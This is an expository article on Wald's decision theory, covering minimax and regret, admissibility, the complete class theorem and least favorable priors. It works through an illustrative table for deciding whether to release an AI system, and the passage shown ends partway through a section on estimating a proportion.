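# Wald's Complete Class Theorem and Least Favorable Priors: What Odds a Minimax Choice Implies

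## Losses, risks and the minimax criterion

Statistical decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose an action when its result depends on facts the decision-maker doesn't know. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed its general form between 1939 and 1950. One criterion he studied, minimax, ranks options by their worst possible result, regardless of how probable that result is. Can a government or an AI company then use minimax to choose its policy on AI risk without stating a probability of catastrophe?

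Minimax is attractive when probabilities are disputed, because it appears not to need them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from 0.001 in a group of skeptics to 0.25 in a group of worried forecasters, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* states its objection to such estimates in its title. It is not clear whether minimax really does without a probability, and a very small example is enough to start on the question.

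### The release table

A developer has finished an AI system and must either release it now or withhold it. The system is either controllable or dangerous, and the developer doesn't know which. Those are the two *states*, the ways the world might be on which the result depends. Releasing and withholding are the two *actions*. For each pair of action and state a number, the *loss*, measures how bad the result is:

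| | Controllable | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | 100 |
| **Withhold** | 40 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative. Withholding a controllable system has a loss of 40 because people go without its benefits. Losses are measured in utility rather than money, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 is exactly as bad as a sure loss of 10. Savage (1972) points out in *The Foundations of Statistics* that minimax theory relies on such a scale too. Someone who refuses to put a probability on "dangerous" still has to average losses wherever the chances are agreed, as with a coin toss.

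Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Releasing has an expected loss of 100p, and withholding has an expected loss of 40(1 − p). The two are equal when 100p = 40(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29. Releasing is better below that point (at p = 0.1, the expected losses are 10 for releasing and 36 for withholding), and withholding is better above it (at p = 0.5, they are 50 and 20). A *prior* is an assignment of probabilities to the states before any observation, here p and 1 − p.

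A developer who won't name p can compare the largest possible loss from each action, which is 100 for releasing and 40 for withholding. The minimax choice between the two actions is therefore to withhold, whatever anyone estimates p to be. A developer who accepts p = 0.25, the figure of Lohn's worried group, would release, because the expected loss is 25 for releasing and 30 for withholding. The minimax developer would still withhold.

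The sizes of the losses, on the other hand, determine which action minimax favors. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) conceded that these numbers can be hard to supply, especially when the decision is to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. As a fallback, he counted every correct decision as 0 and every wrong one as 1. On the release table, that would change both the 100 and the 40 to 1. The worst cases would tie, minimax would no longer favor withholding, and the break-even point would move to p = 1/2. The case for withholding therefore rests on the judgment that releasing a dangerous system is two and a half times as bad as withholding a good one.

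### Observations, rules and risks

Few developers would decide without evidence. Suppose a free safety test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of controllable ones. The *observation* is whether the alarm sounds. A *decision rule* assigns an action to each possible observation, so two observations and two actions give four rules.

The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its expected loss when that state is the true one. Take the rule "withhold on an alarm, release otherwise". If the system is controllable, a false alarm comes 20% of the time and costs 40, for a risk of 8. If the system is dangerous, the test misses it 10% of the time at a cost of 100, for a risk of 10. The other rules work out the same way:

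| Rule | Risk if controllable | Risk if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 |
| Always withhold | 40 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 8 | 10 |
| Defy the test (release only on an alarm) | 32 | 90 |

(Wald's own definition of risk adds the cost of gathering the observations, which is zero here.)

Choosing among rules is hard because each rule has one risk per state and no single overall score. Some comparisons are still easy. For example, following the test has lower risk than defying it in both states. One rule *dominates* another when its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* when no available rule dominates it. The three rules in the table other than defying the test are all admissible. Always releasing, for instance, is the only way to get a risk of exactly 0 when the system is controllable.

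Some dominated rules seem reasonable. Wald gives the example of an experimenter who takes nine readings from a normal distribution and must say whether its mean is below zero. Deciding by the average of the readings dominates deciding by their median, though many sensible people might have picked the median. The great merit of domination is that it needs no prior, but it seldom eliminates all but one rule.

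Wald also allowed *randomized rules*, which choose the action by a chance device with known probabilities. In the release table without the test, a developer who releases with probability 1/4 has a risk of 3/4 × 40 = 30 if the system is controllable and 1/4 × 100 = 25 if it is dangerous. The worst case is therefore 30, compared with 40 for always withholding. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* give an everyday example. A commuter loses 3 by driving in rain and 5 by driving in sun, and loses 5 by taking public transit in rain and 2 in sun. Either choice alone has a worst-case loss of 5, but driving with probability 3/5 and taking transit otherwise reduces the expected loss to 3.8 in both kinds of weather.

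So withholding is the minimax choice only if the developer may not randomize. Someone with a definite p gains nothing by randomizing because, as Savage observes, the expected value of a mixture is an average of the values of the options in it, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

### Two ways to pick a rule

A *Bayes rule* is a decision rule with the smallest average risk under a given prior. It is different from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. At p = 0.1, the average risks in the table above are 10 for always releasing, 36 for always withholding, 37.8 for defying the test and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 for following it, so following the test is the Bayes rule.

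Bayes' theorem gives the same result. After an alarm, the probability of danger rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27 = 1/3, just over the break-even point of 2/7, so the developer withholds. If there is no alarm, it falls to about 0.014, and the developer releases. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the general result that choosing the action that minimizes expected loss for each observation gives a Bayes rule.

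A *minimax rule* is one whose largest risk over all states is as small as possible. Of the four rules in the table, following the test has the smallest worst-case risk, 10. This comparison again doesn't use p, the probability that this particular system is dangerous. It does use the 90% and the 20%, but these probabilities describe how often the alarm sounds for a system of a known kind, and a developer could in principle measure them by running the test many times. The statisticians whom Savage calls objectivists, including Wald, held that a probability like p is either meaningless or not a legitimate input to a statistical problem.

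### Regret

There are two versions of the minimax criterion, and they can disagree. *Regret* is the loss of an action minus the loss of the best action for the state that holds. On the release table the two quantities coincide, because each state has an action that costs 0. Wald treated problems of that sort as typical. Savage thought the criterion indefensible anywhere else unless regret replaced plain loss. (He called regret "loss", which makes his book confusing to read today.)

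His example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one brings a loss of 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it brings a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. The worst-case losses are therefore 1 and 10, so the minimax choice is to throw it away. If the owner can first inspect the ladder for free, any plan that ever uses it still carries some chance of using it while it is defective, which pushes the risk in that state above 1. Throwing it away remains the only minimax rule, however good the inspection. Savage found this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Under regret, throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, and a reliable inspection becomes worth heeding.

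The same oddity appears, without comment, in the University of Washington's notes. A late student can walk and be certain to arrive 2 minutes late, or take a bus and be 0, 0, 2 or 5 minutes late, depending on which of four traffic levels holds. A glance at the street gives a rough clue to the traffic. The minimax rule by plain loss is to walk whatever the street looks like. By regret, always walking has a worst case of 2 minutes, compared with 0.8 minutes for taking the bus only when the street looks clear.

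A small change to the release table would create this problem for the developer. Suppose a dangerous system adds 60 to the loss whatever the developer does, perhaps because a rival is about to release a copy. Withholding now has a loss of 60 in the dangerous state, and any rule that ever releases has a higher expected loss there, so the minimax rule by plain loss is to withhold whatever a test shows. The expected losses of both actions rise by 60p, so the break-even point stays at 2/7. Regret doesn't change either. An unavoidable loss can therefore change the minimax rule without changing the Bayes rule.

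### The game against Nature

Wald drew much of his mathematics from John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Wald's version, Nature picks the state and the statistician picks the decision rule, neither knowing the other's choice. The risk is the amount Nature gains and the statistician loses. In the release table, Nature picks a column and the developer picks a row.

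Nature may also randomize. Picking "dangerous" with probability p defines a prior, so the priors are exactly Nature's randomized strategies. The *least favorable prior* is the one under which the statistician's best reply has the highest expected loss.

Wald anticipated that the picture could be misread as saying that Nature is hostile. "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, he wrote, though he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. Savage reports hearing people say that minimax amounts to assuming a malevolent Nature, and he blames the mistake on confusing plain loss with regret. The release table supports Savage. The worst state in it depends on the action, so a minimax chooser does not treat any one state as the bad one. For a developer who withholds, for example, the worst case is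 that the system was controllable all along.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) soon compared several criteria for such games by the axioms they satisfy, and minimax was not automatically the right one. According to Savage, Wald never argued for it beyond saying that it might appeal to some people. Savage himself offers a modest defense. If the minimax risk is small, a person can tell anyone who advises a different choice that this is the most they stand to lose, and that the adviser can't promise the same. The minimax risk is usually small because observations are cheap. The safety test, for instance, reduces the developer's worst case from 40 to 10.

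The criterion can look foolish when no such observation is available. In a book first published in 1954, Savage imagines being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. A minimax chooser decides by tossing a fair coin. Nearly everyone else would have bet against obsolescence without hesitating, even with no precise probability in mind.

### Wald's programme

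Wald wanted to find one problem that included hypothesis testing, estimation and the design of experiments, more than he wanted to study worst cases. Until about 1940, nearly all theories of testing and estimation assumed that the experimenter decides in advance which observations to make. A hypothesis test is a decision rule with two actions, accept and reject. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the test's risk is the probability of error. An estimate is a decision rule with an action for every value the unknown quantity might have. If the loss is the squared error, the risk of an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) is its variance. The problem includes design when the rule also determines what to observe next and when to stop. For example, a developer who can choose among several safety tests, and can order another after seeing the first result, has a problem of this wider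 kind.

Wald developed the theory over about a decade. His 1939 paper already had losses, risks, Bayes rules and minimax rules, but only for single-stage experiments. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts how the war led him to go beyond these. In early 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that trials of naval shells continued long after an experienced ordnance officer would have known which method was better. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman guessed that a test that used results as they came in might need fewer rounds, and in April Wald devised one. He published the game against Nature in 1945. His book followed in 1950, with the choice of experiment now part of the decision, and he died in a plane crash that December.

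Wald remained wary of priors throughout. Giocoli notes that in 1939 he introduced a hypothetical prior only because it helped him prove theorems, and in his 1950 book Wald repeated that in many problems no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Yet the main result of *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) is about priors. Under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule has a risk at least as low in every state.

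## Why every admissible rule is a Bayes rule

Wald's theorem about priors applies even to people who reject priors. Suppose a developer picks a rule on any grounds at all and checks only that no other rule dominates it. The developer has then picked a rule that is best on average under some prior, whether or not that prior ever crossed their mind. With finitely many states and actions, the result is:

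If there are finitely many states and actions, the losses are known numbers, and every randomized rule is available, each admissible rule is a Bayes rule for at least one prior.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) likens using a dominated rule to shame in the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense of falling below a standard that one endorses oneself. Here the standard is the loss table the analyst wrote, by which another rule is better.

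### Rules as points

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph. Each rule is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk if the system is controllable and whose vertical coordinate is its risk if the system is dangerous, so points lower and further to the left are better. In the release table without the safety test, always releasing is the point (0, 100) and always withholding is (40, 0).

The randomized rules form the line segment between these two points. The earlier mixture, which releases with probability 1/4, is at (30, 25), a quarter of the way up the segment.

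If the prior probability of danger is p, a rule at the point (x, y) has an average risk of (1 − p)x + py. Points with the same average risk lie on a straight line, and the lines for lower averages are parallel to it, further down and to the left. If the line through (0, 0) slides up and to the right, the first of the developer's options it touches are the Bayes rules for p.

The value of p determines the slope of the line. Near p = 0 the line is almost vertical, because only the risk in the controllable state matters much, and near p = 1 it is almost flat. At p = 2/7 it has the same slope as the segment and touches all of it, so every mixture of releasing and withholding is a Bayes rule. At any other p it touches only one end.

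### The proof

For the theorem, we reverse this procedure by starting with a rule and looking for a line. The points for all the rules form the *risk set*. With k states, each point has k coordinates instead of two, but the argument is the same.

The risk set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because it includes randomized rules. For any two rules A and B, a chance device can select A with probability λ and B otherwise. In every state, the risk of this mixture is λ times the risk of A plus (1 − λ) times the risk of B. The mixture's point therefore lies on the segment between the points for A and B, and varying λ from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment.

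A forum post, *Complete Class*, gives an example of why mixtures matter. An agent chooses among three actions in one of two possible worlds, and higher scores are better. Action A scores 2 in both worlds, B scores 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C scores 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither B nor C beats A in both worlds, so A is admissible if mixtures are excluded, yet no prior favors it. Choosing between B and C by a coin toss has an expected score of 5.5 in both worlds, so A is inadmissible once mixtures are allowed.

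Take an admissible rule and call its point r\*. Because the rule is admissible, no attainable point can be reached from r\* by moving down, left, or both. Polson and Zantedeschi enlarge the risk set by adding every point that can be reached from an attainable one by moving up, right, or both, as if the developer could always choose to do worse. The enlarged set is still convex, and r\* is on its boundary. If r\* were in the interior, subtracting a small amount from each of its coordinates would give another point in the enlarged set. Some real rule would then have lower risk than r\* in every state, and the original rule would not be admissible.

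Through any boundary point of a convex set there is a line with the whole set on one side of it. (With three states it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.) In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, such that every point x in the enlarged set satisfies

w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ ≥ w₁r₁\* + … + wₖrₖ\*.

The weights form the *normal vector*, an arrow at right angles to the line. None of them is negative, because adding any positive amount t to the risk of r\* in state j alone gives a point that is still in the enlarged set. At that point, the inequality reduces to t·wⱼ ≥ 0.

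The last step is to divide each weight by their sum. The results are nonnegative and add up to one, so they form a prior. Under that prior, the inequality means that no available rule has a lower average risk than r\*, so r\* is a Bayes rule. In the release table, the line is 5x + 2y = 200, with normal vector (5, 2). Dividing by 7 gives 5/7 for controllable and 2/7 for dangerous, which is the break-even point again.

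*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives the whole proof as "See the picture!", which is reasonable with two states. The argument doesn't depend on what the weights mean. *Complete Class* observes that the states could be people, with each coordinate recording how one person fares. The same steps then lead to something close to John Harsanyi's theorem in favor of utilitarianism, in which a group decision maximizes a weighted sum of individual utilities if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

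### A staged release

Suppose the developer has a third action, a staged release to a small group of monitored users, with a loss of 25 in both states. If the system is controllable, most people get its benefits late. If it is dangerous, it does some damage before the developer can withdraw it.

The new point, (25, 25), lies below the old segment, because 5 × 25 + 2 × 25 is 175, and every point on the segment gives 200. The risk set is now a triangle with corners at (0, 100), (25, 25) and (40, 0), and the old segment is its upper right side. Every mixture of full release and withholding is now inadmissible. For example, the staged release has the same risk as the mixture at (30, 25) in the dangerous state and 5 less in the controllable one.

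The two remaining edges, on the lower left, meet at the staged release. The steep edge, from (0, 100) to (25, 25), lies on the line 3x + y = 100. Its normal vector, scaled so its components sum to one, is (3/4, 1/4), so p is 1/4. The flatter edge, from (25, 25) to (40, 0), lies on 5x + 3y = 200, which gives p = 3/8. Any line through the corner with a slope between those of the two edges doesn't cut into the triangle, so the staged release is a Bayes rule for every p from 1/4 to 3/8.

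The expected losses confirm this. Staged release has an expected loss of 25 for every p. Full release has an expected loss of 100p, which is at least 25 when p is at least 1/4, and withholding has an expected loss of 40(1 − p), which is at least 25 when p is at most 3/8.

| Rule | Risk if controllable | Risk if dangerous | Bayes rule for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | p from 0 to 1/4 |
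| Coin toss: full or staged | 12.5 | 62.5 | p = 1/4 only |
| Staged release | 25 | 25 | p from 1/4 to 3/8 |
| Coin toss: staged or withhold | 32.5 | 12.5 | p = 3/8 only |
| Withhold | 40 | 0 | p from 3/8 to 1 |

So a choice at a corner is optimal under a range of priors, while a choice inside an edge is optimal under exactly one. A developer who tosses a coin between a full and a staged release acts as if p were exactly 1/4, because at any other p one of the two actions is strictly better than the coin toss.

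Lowering the cost of the staged release sharpens the corner and widens the range of p for which the staged release is a Bayes rule. At a cost of 20 in both states, the range would widen to between 1/5 and 1/2. At 200/7 (about 28.6), the corner would flatten into the old segment and the range would shrink to the single value p = 2/7. At any higher cost, the staged release would be inadmissible.

### Evidence and thresholds

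This example includes the safety test again but, for simplicity, leaves out the staged release. The four rules from the earlier table are the corners of a parallelogram, and following the test is the sharp lower-left corner, at (8, 10). The two edges that meet there correspond to priors of 4/49 and 16/21. Following the test is therefore a Bayes rule for any p between about 0.08 and 0.76, so we learn very little about a developer's p from seeing them follow a good test.

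The lecture notes have an example with more rules. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws one ball and must say which urn it came from. The loss is 10 for wrongly naming urn 2 and 6 for wrongly naming urn 1. There are three colors and two possible answers, so there are eight rules that don't randomize. Only four of them are admissible:

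| Name urn 1 on | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Bayes rule when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| no color | 10 | 0 | below 0.15 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| green or blue | 1 | 3.6 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| any color | 0 | 6 | above 0.71 |

Admissible rules follow the strength of the evidence. Green favors urn 1 by 70 to 20, blue favors urn 2 by 40 to 20, and red favors urn 2 by 40 to 10. Red is stronger evidence for urn 2 than blue is, so if a rule names urn 1 on red but not on blue, another rule dominates it. For example, naming urn 1 on red or green has a risk of 2 if the ball came from urn 1 and 3.6 if it came from urn 2. Naming urn 1 on green or blue instead lowers the first risk by 1 and does not raise the second.

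Wald proved the general form of this for any choice between two hypotheses. The Bayes rules are exactly those that divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and compare the ratio with a fixed threshold. If the ratio equals the threshold, the statistician may choose either hypothesis or randomize. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded the standard theory of hypothesis testing, had already shown that tests of this kind with a finite, positive threshold are admissible. Wald described his theorem as in a sense the converse, since it shows that every admissible test is of this kind.

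The threshold is the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two losses. Once the losses are fixed, a statistician who sets a threshold also sets a prior, even without thinking about priors. This is probably the theorem's most telling case on whether a worst-case planner is committed to odds, because Neyman and Pearson built their theory to do without priors.

### When a Bayes rule is admissible

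Without an extra condition, a Bayes rule need not be admissible. Suppose a careless release, which is the full release with the monitoring switched off, has a loss of 0 if the system is controllable and 120 if it is dangerous. The ordinary full release dominates it, with losses of 0 and 100. But a developer who is certain that the system is controllable (p = 0) expects a loss of 0 from either, so both are Bayes rules.

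In the picture, the line for p = 0 is vertical and touches the risk set along the whole segment from (0, 100) to (0, 120). Only the lowest point of that segment is admissible, but all its points tie because an improvement in a state doesn't count when the prior gives that state no weight. Raising p to one in a million breaks the tie in favor of the ordinary release.

Either of two conditions is enough to rule this out:

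- The prior gives every state positive weight. If another rule dominated the Bayes rule, it would have a lower risk in some state and a higher risk in none. Multiplying by positive weights and adding up would give it a lower average risk, which is impossible.
- The Bayes rule is unique, or all the Bayes rules for that prior have identical risks. A rule that dominated one of them would have an average risk at least as low, so it would itself be a Bayes rule with different risks.

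The uniqueness condition covers some priors with zeros. If a developer is certain of danger (p = 1), for example, withholding is the only Bayes rule, so it is admissible. *Complete Class* states its theorem as an "if and only if" about "some prior", and the careless release is a counterexample to the "if" half. The post includes the missing condition one theorem earlier, where it calls a prior without zeros "non-dogmatic".

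The main theorem can promise a prior without zeros when a finite number of rules and their mixtures make up the whole risk set, as in all the examples so far, but not in general. In the finite case the set has flat sides, so the line touching it at an admissible corner can be tilted slightly. With infinitely many possible observations, the boundary may be a smooth curve. If the risk set is a disc that just touches both axes, the point on the vertical axis is admissible because every other point is farther to the right. But only a vertical line can touch the disc there, so the only prior for that rule is p = 0.

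### Complete classes

The theorem's name comes from restating it in terms of complete classes. A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it dominates that rule. We can therefore limit the search to a complete class without losing anything. The class of all rules is trivially complete, so the aim is to find smaller ones. A complete class is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is complete. When a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. Wald credits Erich Lehmann with the idea of a complete class and the first result about one.

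A class is *essentially complete* if, for every rule, it contains one whose risk is at least as low in every state. This is a slightly lower standard than completeness because the risk need not be lower in any state. The difference matters when rules tie. Suppose the developer could stage the release by region or by number of users, with a loss of 25 in both states either way. A class that includes only the regional plan of the two can be essentially complete, but it is not complete because no rule in it dominates the plan based on number of users.

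In one kind of case, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule but the Bayes rules don't form a complete class. Wald gives an example with a single state and an infinite sequence of rules whose risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each rule is worse than the next, so none is admissible, and "every admissible rule is a Bayes rule" is true only because there are no admissible rules. The risk set contains points arbitrarily close to 0 but not 0 itself, so there are no Bayes rules either, and they can't form a complete class.

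Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, treats the two claims separately. With finitely many states, every admissible rule is Bayes, and the risk set only needs to be convex, which randomization guarantees. For the Bayes rules to form a complete class, Chaganty also assumes that the risk set has lower boundary points (points in its closure that no other point in the closure improves on) and is *closed from below*, meaning that it contains all of them.

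Problems like the release table satisfy this automatically. With k actions and m possible observations, there are kᵐ rules that don't randomize, and the lecture notes prove that every other rule is a mixture of them. The risk set is therefore a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and includes its edges.

Removing the inadmissible Bayes rules from the complete class leaves the minimal complete class. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied how to identify that class when there are finitely many distributions (the states) and decisions. One way to screen out rules like the careless release is to break ties with a further prior. The full and careless releases tie at p = 0, but the full release does better in a second comparison at p = 1. Any rule that remains after a series of such comparisons is admissible, provided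 that every state has positive weight in at least one of them.

### What Wald proved, and what Le Cam relaxed

Wald showed in 1947 that the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class for experiments planned in advance. His 1950 book also covers experiments that proceed in stages, and there he needed two senses of "Bayes". A rule is a Bayes solution *in the strict sense* if it has the smallest average risk under some single prior. It is a Bayes solution *in the wide sense* if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its average risk and the smallest possible average risk shrinks to zero.

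A standard estimation problem shows the difference. The task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single reading, with squared error as the loss. Using the reading itself as the estimate has a risk of 1, whatever the mean is. By a formula in the lecture notes, the best rule has an average risk of 0.9 under a normal prior with variance 9, and 0.99 under one with variance 99. The gap between the two rules' average risks is positive for every such prior but approaches zero as the prior's variance grows, so using the reading is a Bayes solution in the wide sense.

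Wald's general theorem is that the Bayes solutions in the wide sense form a complete class among rules with bounded risk. He assumed, among other things, that the losses are bounded, that the cost of an experiment grows without limit as observations accumulate, and that the set of final decisions is *compact* (roughly, finitely many decisions can approximate all of them as closely as desired, and no limiting decision is missing). If the set of states is also compact and the losses vary continuously with the state, the Bayes solutions in the strict sense form a complete class. The same is true whenever there are finitely many states and final decisions and the number of observations is fixed.

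Wald's proof starts with any rule that is not a Bayes solution and subtracts that rule's risk in each state from all the losses in that state. The starting rule then has a risk of 0 in every state, so the minimax rule for the altered problem can't have a risk above 0 in any state. In the original problem, that minimax rule is therefore at least as good as the starting rule in every state. Wald had already shown that a minimax rule is a Bayes solution in the wide sense, and the subtraction doesn't affect that property. The two rules' risks must then differ in some state, so the minimax rule dominates the starting rule.

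For example, in the release table with the staged option, the rule that releases fully with probability 1/4 and otherwise withholds has risks of 30 and 25. Subtracting these risks from the losses in each state gives −30 and 75 for full release, −5 and 0 for the staged release, and 10 and −25 for withholding. The minimax rule for these figures stages the release with probability 7/8 and withholds with probability 1/8, for a risk of −3.125 in both states. In the original table its risks are 26.875 and 21.875, lower than those of the starting rule in both states. The method also supplies a prior, p = 3/8, for which the new rule is a Bayes rule.

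Wald knew that his conditions excluded many estimation problems in their usual form, including estimating a normal mean, where the possible estimates are unbounded. He thought that restricting the mean to a finite interval was a minor limitation, since in practice people can usually name one. He also noted that a weaker condition would cover these problems, but he avoided it because it would have made the proofs much more complicated. Lucien Le Cam relaxed the boundedness and compactness conditions in his 1955 paper *An Extension of Wald's Theory of Statistical Decision Functions*.

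### What the proof assumed

The finite proof uses each of the following assumptions, and inferring a prior from a real choice requires all but the last.

- Someone has listed the states, and the list is finite. Each state has its own coordinate. A possibility that nobody listed has no coordinate, so it can't get any weight in the resulting prior.
- The chance of each observation in each state is known, like the 90% and 20% for the safety test. *Complete Class* offers a way around this, which is to count the error as part of the state. "Dangerous, and the alarm stays silent" then becomes a separate state from "dangerous, and the alarm sounds", at the price of a longer list.
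- The losses are known and finite. If releasing a dangerous system cost 200 rather than 100, the staged release would be a Bayes rule for p from 1/8 to 3/8, so the same choice would fit different odds. Infinite losses have no place on the graph at all. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a forecaster who estimates the chance of an event by its past frequency. After ten trials without a failure, the forecast is zero, and under a common scoring rule (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) a failure on the next trial brings an infinite loss.
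- The risk set is convex, which in the release table means that the developer is able and willing to let a chance device decide. If the staged release cost 30 in both states, no single action would dominate it, and no value of p would make it a Bayes rule. Only a mixture of full release and withholding dominates it.
- The risk set is closed from below. Without this, an admissible rule still has a prior, but there may be no admissible rule to choose.

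## Finding the least favorable prior

A minimax rule is usually harder to find than a Bayes rule, because the worst state depends on the rule. One way around this is to solve Nature's side of the game first, by looking for the least favorable prior. When the game has a solution, the minimax rule is one of the Bayes rules for that prior.

### Two values

R(θ, δ) is the risk of rule δ in state θ, and r(π, δ) is the average risk of δ under the prior π. The *minimax value* is the smallest worst-case risk that any rule can achieve. For each prior, there is a smallest average risk that any rule can achieve. The *maximin value* is the largest of these over all priors, and a prior that reaches it is least favorable.

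The maximin value is never above the minimax value. For any prior π and any rule δ,

min over all rules of r(π, ·) ≤ r(π, δ) ≤ max over all states of R(·, δ).

The left inequality holds because δ is only one of the possible replies to π, and the right one holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Every prior therefore gives a lower bound on the minimax value, and every rule gives an upper bound. In the release table, p = 1/2 gives a lower bound of 20, and always withholding gives an upper bound of 40.

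The gap can't always be closed. If the developer may not randomize, the minimax value is 40 but the maximin value is 200/7, about 28.6. With randomization and finitely many states, the two values are equal as long as the losses are bounded from below. Hult, in *Decision theory*, proves this with a variant of the argument for the complete class theorem. With two states, the points whose coordinates are both at most s form a quarter-plane. As s increases, the quarter-plane first touches the risk set when s equals the minimax value, V. At that point, the risk set and the inside of the quarter-plane are convex and don't overlap, so a line separates them, and its normal vector again gives a prior. The corner of the quarter-plane, (V, V), has an average of V under any prior. Every rule lies on the far side of the line, so no rule has an average risk below V under the prior the line gives.

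In the release table, the corner moves up the diagonal until it meets the segment between releasing and withholding at (200/7, 200/7). The separating line is again 5x + 2y = 200. Wald called a game "strictly determined" when its two values agree, and he wrote a chapter of his 1950 book on when this happens with infinitely many strategies.

### A check that works on guesses

Suppose somebody proposes a prior π₀ and a rule δ₀. There is a short way to confirm both at once:

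If δ₀ is a Bayes rule for π₀, and its risk in every state is at most r(π₀, δ₀), then δ₀ is minimax and π₀ is least favorable.

The proof is a single chain:

minimax value ≤ max R(·, δ₀) ≤ r(π₀, δ₀) = min r(π₀, ·) ≤ maximin value.

The first step holds because δ₀ is one of the available rules, and the second is the assumption about its risks. The equality holds because δ₀ is a Bayes rule for π₀, and the last step holds because π₀ is one of the available priors. Since the maximin value can't exceed the minimax value, all the quantities in the chain are equal. The pair (π₀, δ₀) is a *saddle point*, which means neither Nature nor the statistician can gain by changing only their own choice.

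An average equals the largest number in it only if all the weight is on that number. So the prior must put all its probability on states where the risk of δ₀ is at its maximum. The lecture notes *Minimax Estimation* add that if δ₀ is the only Bayes rule for π₀, it is also the only minimax rule.

It doesn't matter where π₀ came from, which is why a good guess is a legitimate method.

### Plotting the smallest expected loss

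With two states, a prior is a single number p, so a graph is enough to find the least favorable prior. In the release table, the smallest expected loss at p is the lower of 100p and 40(1 − p). It rises from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 200/7 at the break-even point, p = 2/7, then falls back to 0 at p = 1.

The prior alone doesn't determine the rule, because every mixture of the two actions is a Bayes rule under it. The minimax rule must also keep the risk at or below 200/7 in both states. A developer who releases with probability q has a risk of 40(1 − q) if the system is controllable and 100q if it is dangerous. Both are at most 200/7 only when q = 2/7, so the minimax rule is to release with probability 2/7, which has a risk of about 28.6 in both states.

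The two appearances of 2/7 are easy to confuse. One is Nature's probability of danger and the other is the developer's probability of releasing. They match here because the right action costs 0 in each state, and they come apart in other versions of the table:

| Version of the release table | Least favorable p | Minimax rule | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 2/7 | Release with probability 2/7 | 28.6 |
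| Staged release added, at a cost of 25 | Anything from 1/4 to 3/8 | Staged release | 25 |
| Free safety test added | 16/21 (about 0.76) | Follow the test with probability 20/21, otherwise withhold | 9.5 |
| 60 added to both losses if dangerous | 1 | Withhold | 60 |

The graph for the staged release has a flat top, so a range of priors is least favorable. In the last row the graph never falls, because past p = 2/7 the smallest expected loss is 40 + 20p, which is highest when danger is certain. If the developer uses regret instead of loss, the peak moves back to p = 2/7.

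The row for the safety test is perhaps the most surprising. The developer learns more about the system from the test, but the least favorable probability of danger rises from 0.29 to 0.76. If running the test adds c to the loss in either state, the least favorable probability is p = (32 − c)/42. That is 1/2 when c is 11, and it is back to 2/7 when c reaches 20, the point at which the test stops being worth running.

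In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) encountered the same effect in a more realistic problem. A researcher has an estimate of a policy's benefit and can recommend for or against the policy now or pay for a follow-up study. They judge rules by worst-case regret and compute the cost at which a follow-up stops being worthwhile, given the existing evidence. Because the least favorable prior shifts with that cost, they needed a series of lemmas to prove the seemingly obvious result that making a follow-up more expensive never makes the rule more likely to recommend one. They also reanalyzed 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming an illustrative rollout of $10 million. The median break-even cost was only about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000. At a price of $500,000, the rule recommended a follow-up for three programs.

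Ties, flat tops and mistakes are easy to spot in a plot. But a problem with three states requires a surface instead of a curve, and one with four can't be drawn.

### Looking for constant risk

If a Bayes rule has the same risk in every state, its average risk equals its largest risk, so it passes the check. One can therefore take a convenient family of priors, work out the Bayes rule for each, and look for a prior whose rule has constant risk.

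The standard example is estimating a proportion. So far the developer has known that the safety test catches 90% of dangerous systems. Suppose instead that this rate is an unknown θ. To estimate it, the developer runs the test on n systems known to be dangerous and counts X alarms. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. The possible states are now the numbers from 0 to 1, so a prior is a distribution over that interval.

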